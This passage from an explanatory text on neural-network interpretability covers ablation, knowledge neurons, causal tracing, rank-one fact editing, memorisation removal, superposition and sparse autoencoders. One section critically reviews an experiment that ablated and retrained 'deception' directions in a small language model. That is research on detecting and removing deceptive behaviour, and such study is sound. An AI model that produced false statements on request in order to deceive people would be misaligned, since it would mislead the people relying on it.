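Only replacing the unit's value with its average removes the signal. Using the value from another French text leaves the signal unchanged, and using one from a text in another language reverses it. Setting the value to zero reverses the signal, makes it five times as strong, and activates the later unit for the first time. If the model then fails, the failure may have nothing to do with French. The straight-line rule can't be relied on at this dose, because Ahmad and colleagues established it only for doses between −1 and 1.

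Rushing and Nanda found similar problems in a real model. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and looked at the words it normally helped most. When they replaced the head's output with zeros, the rescaling enlarged the remaining scores in every case. This happened in 98.75% of cases when they used the average output instead, and in 90.66% when they used values from other text. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the right word's score even though the head had been helping. No later layer uses that head's output, so the rescaling must have been responsible. They recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the rescaling's divisor at its normal value during the ablation.

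Jonas and Kording's results also depend on how they disabled the transistors. They fixed each one on, which made it send a signal it would not normally send, so fixing them off might have produced a different list of failures. Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, found that deleting neurons from a simulation of the moth's sense of smell affected the output differently from more realistic damage, in which swollen nerve fibres let only some of their signals through.

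### When an ablated behaviour returns

The networks described so far were not retrained after the damage. Delahunt and colleagues also retrained their damaged simulated moths, with five puffs of an odour. This fully restored the strength of the output when the damage affected less than about 25% of the receptor neurons. For neurons deeper in the system, it did so only when the damage affected up to about 8% of them.

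Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, alternated removal and retraining in DistilGPT-2, a language model with only 82 million weights. The aim was to remove "deception", which here meant writing a false statement when asked for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each cycle had four steps:

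1. Run the model on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements and find the directions with the highest "deception score".
2. Remove up to 50 of these directions.
3. Train the model for five rounds on false statements only.
4. Measure the deception score and the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Over ten cycles, the score fell after every removal and recovered during training, with no lasting decline. Perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, so the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Kapelko took these results as evidence that deception is distributed and entangled with the model's other abilities.

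The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Training on false statements could teach a network to produce them even if it had never done so before, so their return after training does not show that the model had kept the ability elsewhere. The rise in perplexity happened mostly during training, and training on one narrow kind of text can make a model worse at everything else. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment had no comparison with removing random directions. Training a copy of the model in the same way without removing anything would also have helped.

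The deception score is also a problem. It divides a direction's highest activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones. The highest value in a set is normally above the average, so even a direction unrelated to falsehood can score well above 1. The calculation also leaves out removed directions, so removing the highest-scoring ones would lower the score even if the model kept writing exactly the same statements. The experiment shows that a small model can regain this kind of activity after retraining, but it does not show where the ability was before.

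### What an ablation allows us to infer

Millière and Buckner write in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that an intervention supports a claim about representation only if the disturbance itself could not explain the result. Each result below has at least one such alternative explanation, and in most cases a further experiment could test it.

| Result | What could explain it besides the obvious reading | A test that would help |
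|---|---|---|
| Removing the part has no effect | Another part is enough, later parts compensate, or the prompts did not require it | Remove several parts together, or hold later parts at their normal values |
| Removing the part abolishes a behaviour | The part passes on or rescales what others store, or the replacement value causes the failure | Try other replacement values and a wider range of behaviours |
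| Removing the part improves performance | The part opposes another one, or rescaling enlarges the remaining scores | Remove both parts, or keep the divisor fixed |
| The behaviour returns after retraining | The network has learned it again from the beginning | Compare how fast a network that never had it learns it |

Gupta and colleagues used one of these tests to see how much difference the compensating heads made, holding those heads at their normal output.

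If a model still answers "France" without its Paris unit, the unit may have been supplying the answer before it was removed. If the model stops answering "France", it depended on the unit under the test conditions, but the unit may not have stored the fact.

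## Locating and editing facts in language models

The simple attribution score that Shilov and colleagues used is zero for a unit whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by measuring how fast the output changes at many activations between zero and the unit's normal activation.

### Integrated gradients for one unit

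Suppose a unit's normal activation is 4, and the probability of the right answer depends on its activation *h* as follows:

$$P(h) = 0.9 - 0.05\,(4-h)^2$$

The experimenter raises the activation from 0 to 4 in equal steps and records the rate of change at each step. With four steps, the results are:

| Activation | Probability of the right answer | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
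| 2 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 |

The score is the average rate multiplied by the normal activation, or 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. The simple score uses only the last row, so it is 4 × 0 = 0. With 20 steps the score is 0.76, and it approaches 0.8 as the steps get smaller.

That limit is the difference between the probability at the normal activation (0.9) and at zero (0.1). So when only one unit changes, an exact integrated gradient equals the effect of zero ablation. It therefore has the same weaknesses as zero ablation. For example, self-repair can hide a unit's contribution.

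### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this score to look for units that express particular facts. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks and has 12 layers of 3,072 units. For each fact, they followed four steps:

1. Write the fact as several prompts with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
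2. Score each unit at the position of the blank, using 20 steps.
3. For each prompt, keep the units that score above 20% of the highest score.
4. Keep only the units that pass for most of the prompts, since a unit that responds to one particular wording should fail on the others.

This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. The cut-off in the last step had been adjusted to give an average of two to five. On average, two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

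Setting a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing units chosen only for high activation lowered it by 1.5%. But a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which may still be the highest of any word. The test is also partly circular, because the units were chosen by a score that is high when zeroing a unit lowers this same probability. Texts that Dai and colleagues collected from the web provide better evidence. The units had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject.

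The suppression test did not measure the effect on other facts. Dai and colleagues examined this in a smaller experiment, erasing whole kinds of fact. For each kind, they took the 20 units that appeared most often and set their outgoing weights to zero.

| Kind of fact erased | Rise in perplexity for that kind | Rise for other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
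| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The damage was selective, which is evidence that sets of units serve a kind of fact, but not that each fact has its own unit. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace individual facts by changing the outgoing weights of about four units. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random units.

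### Do these units hold knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, the method identified one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural unit also made other plural words, such as "two" and "several", less likely. The change affected "scattered" as well, which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that such units reflect which words tend to occur together.

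They also found that the effects were usually too weak to change the model's choice. Zeroing the units reversed at most 5.2% of its choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, they cited tests by other researchers in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

The low success rates are a serious objection to the claim that a few units store a fact. The grammar result is weaker evidence against it, since the same layers could store both grammar and facts. Dai and colleagues had also presented their edits as a proof of concept and expected changing more units to work better.

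*Darkness Visible* raises a different objection, that units which matter for nearly every prompt can't be where one fact is stored. Its replication scored the units of one layer on 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring units for each prompt belonged to a group of 27 that help to route information, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight units from this group were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the prompts concerned facts as different as Berlin and the symbol for gold. Zeroing the top 20 units together raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. However, Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the units for different kinds of fact in BERT, so the overlap may depend on the model or on how strictly the experimenter filters the units.

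The evidence for single units is stronger at the position of the name, where Yona and colleagues looked, than at the blank. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of their top units for people, places and things were in the first six of 28 layers, and nearly all of these units kept the same role after further training to follow instructions. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families they tested. Most of Dai and colleagues' units, by contrast, were in BERT's last layers. These findings are compatible because a unit near the input could identify Paris and another near the output could favour the word "France", while the link between them lies somewhere else.

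### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for that link with a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
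3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean values at one word position and layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much those values can recover.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the running list at layer 15 for the last part of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of the ordinary units there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

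In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but held the later outputs of the feed-forward units at their corrupted values. Restoring early layers then had much less effect, so those layers must act partly through the feed-forward units in the middle layers. They proposed that the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Restoration can show that a state is enough to bring back the answer, but not that the model needs that state or which weights store the fact.

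### Rewriting one association

Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact by editing one middle layer. They treated the outgoing weights of its units as a matrix memory of the kind Kohonen analysed. The input pattern *k* is the activations of the layer's units at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The output pattern *v* is what the layer should add to the running list to produce the new answer. They found *v* by a search in which they also tried to preserve the model's other predictions about the subject.

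If *W* is the matrix of weights, the edit is

$$W^{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the output we want and the output the layer gives now. The matrix *C* describes which input patterns tend to occur, estimated from Wikipedia text. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, *C* drops out:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{T}}{k^{T}k}$$

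This is the same operation as deleting one pair from a matrix memory and storing another in its place. In the earlier example with four input units, the input *k* = (1, 1, 1, 1) gave the output (4, −4). Changing the output to (−4, 4) means adding (−8, 8). The dot product of *k* with itself is 4, so the edit subtracts 2 from every weight of output 1 and adds 2 to every weight of output 2.

| | Weights before | Weights after | Output for (1, 1, 1, 1) after | Output for (1, 1, −1, −1) after |
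|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Output 2 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first pair now has its new output, and the second still gives (4, 4), as it did before.

Real inputs overlap, and *C* reduces the unwanted changes this causes. Suppose the only two inputs are (1, 1), which we want to change, and (1, 0), which we want to leave alone. The simple edit would also apply half of the change to (1, 0). Including *C* changes the direction of the edit from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which does not affect (1, 0).

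To test the method, Meng and colleagues edited thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They checked whether the model now gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, even when the prompt was reworded. They also checked whether the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects.

| Method | False answer preferred | In other wordings | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
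|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Retraining one layer on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron edits barely changed the answers, while the rank-one edits nearly always worked and did little harm to similar facts. These results are good evidence that a layer can work as an associative memory, with each association spread over many units.

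Successfully editing a fact in a layer is limited evidence that the original fact was stored there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that the editing method starts from the observation that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. An experimenter can therefore write a new association into a matrix that never held the old one.

The edits also change less than one would expect from a change of belief. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, the output had people with a toothache going to a lawyer but people with "tooth pain" still going to a dentist. They took such failures as evidence that the layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

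A matrix memory would fail in the same ways. It returns an output for each input, so changing its response to "Canada" does not change its response to "Rome". An edit for "toothache" affects its response to "tooth pain" only to the extent that the two produce similar input patterns. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that each direction of a fact needs its own edit. The failures are therefore evidence against calling the stored item a belief, but not against the idea that the layer stores associations.

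### Why locating and editing can disagree

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact and also edited it at nine layers.

At layer 6, where rank-one edits are usually made in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

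This is partly because there was little variation to explain. On average, the edits achieved over 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from that layer. But the result also held for other measures of success, including whether an edit carried over to new wordings and left similar subjects unchanged, and for another set of facts and another model.

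Tracing can recover the right answer from particular layers even though editing works almost anywhere. To explain this, Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Suppose layers 5, 10 and 15 add 2, 6 and 2 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing would point to layer 10. If an edit makes layer 5 add 12 to the score for "Paris" instead of 2 to the score for "Seattle", the model will answer "Paris", because 12 is more than the remaining 8, even though layer 10 still adds 6 to the score for "Seattle".

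Meng and colleagues had found a better match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. Edits to GPT-2 XL carried over to new wordings best when made around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. Both results can be true if the middle layers are a good place to insert any fact about a subject, regardless of where the model stores the old fact. Earlier layers have already identified the subject, and later layers can still use what the edit adds.

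Hase and colleagues expected location to matter more for erasing a fact than for replacing it, but tracing was hardly more useful for erasing. Their edits "erased" a fact by making the right answer less probable, and changing a layer can do that by counteracting the answer without removing the fact from where it is stored. Tracing best predicted which edits would work when the task resembled tracing, with the model trained to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone did.

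*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes locating a fact and then editing it as one of the mainstream approaches to model editing. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns simple facts because they have a clear subject and a clear right answer. It adds that other kinds of learning may not follow the same pattern.

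Some edits are also reversible. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes earlier work that restored the original facts by removing the strongest directions from the edited weights. We would expect this if an edit adds one strong direction to the weights and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Removing that direction would restore what the edited layer did before, so the recovery doesn't show that the old fact had survived in other layers.

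### Tests with a known answer

When a method identifies certain units as the location of a fact, researchers usually have no independent way to check the result. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random set of units and trained only the outgoing weights of those units until the model had memorised the sentence. They then had each method produce a list of units of fixed length, and scored it by the share of the chosen units that the list included.

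A second test used texts that the models had memorised during their original training. Nobody knew where these texts were stored, so Chang and colleagues switched off the units that each method identified. If a method worked well, switching off those units should make the model forget the chosen text but still remember the others.

The study compared five methods, including integrated gradients, removing units one at a time, and picking the most active units. The five ranked in the same order on both tests. The best, Hard Concrete, came from research on making networks smaller. Switching off the 0.5% of units it identified in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the chosen text on average. But with every method, removing the chosen text also damaged other memorised texts.

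The agreement between the tests is good evidence that the better methods find units that matter. The planted texts are artificial, though, since ordinary training can change all the weights and doesn't confine each text to units chosen in advance. Finding a planted set therefore doesn't show that ordinary memories have such sets. The damage to other texts suggests that the model's own memories share units, as in a distributed store. *LACUNA* (2026) is a newer testbed for how precisely methods locate what they are meant to make a model forget.

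Researchers can also build a network in which facts have definite places. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory divided into many parts. For each fact tested, one part carried 93 to 98% of the weight when the model read from its memory, and changing a different part left recall intact. The model can also read a fact from the same part when that fact is the second step of a longer question, so an edit to the fact can carry over to the longer question. Edits carry over less well in ordinary models. Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits carried over to new wordings about 90% of the time, but to questions that depended on the edited fact only about 50% of the time. For example, after an edit changes the university a person attended, the model should also change its answer about the city where that person studied.

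### Separating memorised text from reasoning

An experimenter can also look for what many memories have in common, without locating each one. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text in general from OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public.

Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in some direction. Suppose every text relies on one direction in the weights, with a curvature of 1 for each text, so its average is 1. Another direction matters only for reciting one passage in 10,000. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.01. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those used to recite particular memorised passages.

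To estimate this, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million words and word parts through the model. They found a set of input patterns *v* for each weight matrix, and a set of output patterns *u*. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of outer products, the same form as a matrix memory:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{T}$$

A term's estimated curvature is the average squared strength of its input pattern multiplied by the average squared sensitivity of the model's error to its output pattern. In three of the model's 32 layers, Merullo and colleagues kept the terms with the highest curvature, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

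The model had recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and after the edit it recited 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The effects on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
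| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. It fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

The separation is real but incomplete. The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. At one layer, the half of the input patterns with the lowest curvature was only about 23% more active on memorised text than on other text. A simpler edit, which ignored curvature and removed the weakest directions of the matrices, gave nearly the same result, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect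 some to return with further training. They also don't know whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorised sums or because exact calculation needs directions that little else uses.

A second experiment shows more clearly what the edit removed. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier after giving 10% of its training pictures random labels, which it could only memorise. After the edit, the share of these pictures given their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier could evidently recognise most of the randomly labelled pictures before the edit, but the memorised labels had overridden that ability.

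### What each scale of search can find

The evidence that single units store facts is weak. The strongest results concern units that give access to a person or place, mainly in one model, and these units can do that without storing the facts they help to recall. The evidence for storage in sets of units is stronger, because removing a chosen set can erase much of a text or one kind of fact. However, the sets overlap, so each memory doesn't have its own separate set of units.

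Layers are a useful guide to the order of processing. Averaged over many facts, the middle layers matter most when the model processes the subject's name. For an individual fact, the layer that matters most is a poor predictor of where an edit will work, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

Editing along directions in the weights gives the most precise control. A rank-one edit can replace one association and leave most similar ones intact, and no edit to a few units has matched this in these tests. But the experimenter constructs that direction for the new fact, so the edit's success shows how a layer can store an association without showing that training stored the old one the same way. The curvature method starts from directions in the trained weights, but it separates memorised text as a class and can't pick out one passage.

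## Features spread over many units

Rank-one edits and the curvature method both work on directions in the weights. An experimenter can also look for a feature's direction in the activations and try to remove the feature there.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
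- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The units here can take negative values, and their activations are the sum of the directions of all the active features. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction.

| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
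| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings for B and C should be 0 but are −0.5. This error is called interference, and a next layer that replaces negative readings with zero removes it. When A and B are both active, their readings are half what they should be. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the next layer receives the same readings as when none is active. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

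Switching off a unit affects the three features differently:

| Active feature | Its reading, intact | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Removing unit 1 erases A but leaves B and C easy to recognise, so an experimenter might call unit 1 "the A unit" and overlook its part in B and C. Without unit 2, B and C produce identical activations, so the next layer receives the same input for both. Removing either unit cuts the total of the three readings from 3 to 1.5. If all three directions were rotated by 45 degrees, removing unit 1 would still leave a total of 1.5, but A would keep 50% of its reading, B 7% and C 93%. The total loss therefore depends on how many units the experimenter removes, and its division among the features depends on how their directions happen to line up with the units.

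### When training gives a feature its own unit

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when they would represent more features than they had units. Each input was a list of invented features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list into fewer units and then reconstruct it, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others.

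With five features and two units, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were active. If they were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. If each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version that did not replace negative readings with zero never represented more features than it had units, because negative interference then caused errors too.

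Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets. For A in the three-feature example, the share is

$$D_A = \frac{|A|^2}{(\hat{A}\cdot A)^2 + (\hat{A}\cdot B)^2 + (\hat{A}\cdot C)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is A's direction scaled to length 1. In larger networks with equally important features, these shares clustered at particular fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/3 for triangles. Networks do not always find room for everything. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of model and distinguishes full superposition, in which the network represents every feature, from partial superposition, in which it sacrifices some.

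In these networks it makes no sense to ask whether a feature has its own unit. Nothing happens to the units one by one, so we could rotate all the directions, rotate the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another set of networks in which each of the compressing units replaced negative totals with zero. With ten features of decreasing importance and five units, the best networks they found were as follows:

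| How often each feature was active | What the five units represented |
|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | One feature each |
| 20–50% | Three features with their own units, and three more sharing two units |
| About 12% | One feature with its own unit, and six more sharing four units |
| 5–8% | Eight features sharing all five units |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each using a pair of units |

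A feature was most likely to get its own unit if it was important and the features were often active. The task for these networks did not require the zeroing rule, so Elhage and colleagues also tried one that did, which was to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 units. Every unit still served a single feature when the features were active in 30% of inputs. At 10%, some units served more than one feature, and at 0.1% every unit served many.

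The absolute-value task shows why applying a rule to each unit separately can favour aligning features with single units. The absolute value of *p* is max(0, *p*) + max(0, −*p*), so two units that respond only to *p* can compute it exactly. If a unit responded to *p* + *q* instead, it would register neither when *p* was 1 and *q* was −1, because the sum would be 0. This mistake is serious if *p* and *q* are often active together, but almost harmless if they never are.

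Large language models provide similar evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of parts that could make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer parts when they chose units than when they chose entries in the list of numbers that a layer of units outputs. The model applies a nonlinear function to each unit but not to each entry in that list. We would not expect such a large difference if features had no tendency to line up with units.

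Training can thus produce a local code, a distributed code or a mixture, even within one layer. Finding out which a particular network has requires measurement, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much superposition a network contains.

### Why sparse features can be recovered

Superposition resembles holographic storage in that many items share the same parts, but the two differ in how many items are present at once. A matrix memory permanently adds every stored pair into the same weights, whereas a network's activations on one input contain only that input's active features.

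The earlier matrix memory with four input units stored two pairs, but nobody trying to separate them could work out from the weights alone which pairs they were. Two different pairs would have produced exactly the same weights: the input (1, 1, 0, 0) with the output (2, 0), and the input (0, 0, 1, 1) with the output (0, −2).

Suppose that most inputs to the two units that represent A, B and C contain only one of these features. If we plot the activations of unit 1 against those of unit 2 for thousands of inputs, most points lie along three lines from the centre. We could find the three directions without knowing what A, B and C meant. If all three features were usually active in varying amounts, the points would fill the space between the lines. We couldn't recover the amounts from the two activations, because adding the same amount to all three features leaves both units unchanged.

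Elhage and colleagues relate this to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one. This is impossible in general, but it often works if most of the numbers in the long list are zero. They also point out that a layer has room for many such features. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

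### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Kapelko used to look for deception, automate this search. They rewrite a model's activations *x* as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The strength $f_i$ says how much of each direction to use, and training sets the directions $d_i$, the weights $e_i$ and the constants *b* and $c_i$. Training aims to make the following quantity small:

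$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, |d_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The activations for feature B were (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains B's direction can reproduce them with that one direction at strength 1. A dictionary with only directions along the two units needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total penalty of 1.37 instead of 1, so training favours B's own direction.

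Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the running list of numbers halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active at each position in the text.

One direction in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active direction on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another direction responded to many kinds of error in computer code, including a misspelling, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English.

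To test whether the model uses a direction, the experimenters set its strength to zero and measured the change in the output. For the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', they removed each active direction in turn and measured the effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Of the two directions with the largest effects, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. An attribution score had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of removal.

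The opposite test is to add a direction where it is normally absent. When the experimenters turned up a direction for addition, the model treated a function that multiplied 1 by 2 as if it added them and answered 3. Turning up the direction for code errors made it produce an error message for correct code. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they turned up the direction for the bridge.

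The directions are unlikely to be accidents of the autoencoder's training, because their effects matched interpretations that the experimenters had already made from other texts. But the experimenters added each direction at three to ten times its normal maximum strength. Even a strong effect at that level is weaker evidence about what the direction does at normal strengths, and the same is true of the effects of multiplying a unit's activation by −3.

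### What the dictionaries miss

The 34-million dictionary had directions for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active directions to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion words or word parts. Many directions are never active, including about 65% of those in their largest dictionary.

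Concepts also split as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary had one direction for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The number of parts a concept seems to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chooses.

The dictionaries also reconstructed the activations incompletely, accounting for at least 65% of the variation. The remaining variation, up to 35%, might be noise or might contain features that the autoencoder failed to find. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard for judging a dictionary, because nobody knows the model's true features.

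If a dictionary described real parts of the model, retraining it from a different random start should produce much the same directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and counted the directions in each transcoder that had a close match in the other.

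| Size of dictionary | Directions found again | Share of dictionary | Of these, directions that match a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of directions that reappeared. The directions that didn't reappear may still describe something real, since a second run could divide the same concept differently, but an experimenter can't assume that any one of them is a part of the model.

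Dictionaries also offer little advantage when the experimenter already knows what to look for. A simpler method is to fit a probe, a single direction chosen to separate labelled examples, such as French texts from other texts. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 such tasks, in which sparse autoencoders did no better than standard probes. Templeton and colleagues had found an advantage, but they built their probes from only a few examples. A dictionary is probably most useful for suggesting features that nobody thought to look for.

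### The case for single units

Single units have done better in recent comparisons than early work on superposition would suggest. To study verb agreement, Arora and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They kept a chosen set of units active and fixed all the others at their averages. About 200 units, counted separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. It took about as many directions from sparse autoencoders to do the same.

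Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the entries of a layer's output instead of its units. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, units still looked somewhat less efficient than autoencoder directions. A newer attribution method, which treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it assigns credit, removed this difference.

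Arora and colleagues then asked an instruction-following version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 units with high credit and picked out 23 whose descriptions they could relate to steps in the reasoning, such as going from Dallas to Texas. Turning down the units for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. On 50 such questions, changing the activation of one unit in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That unit matters for many states, so it seems to help with the step from state to capital rather than store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

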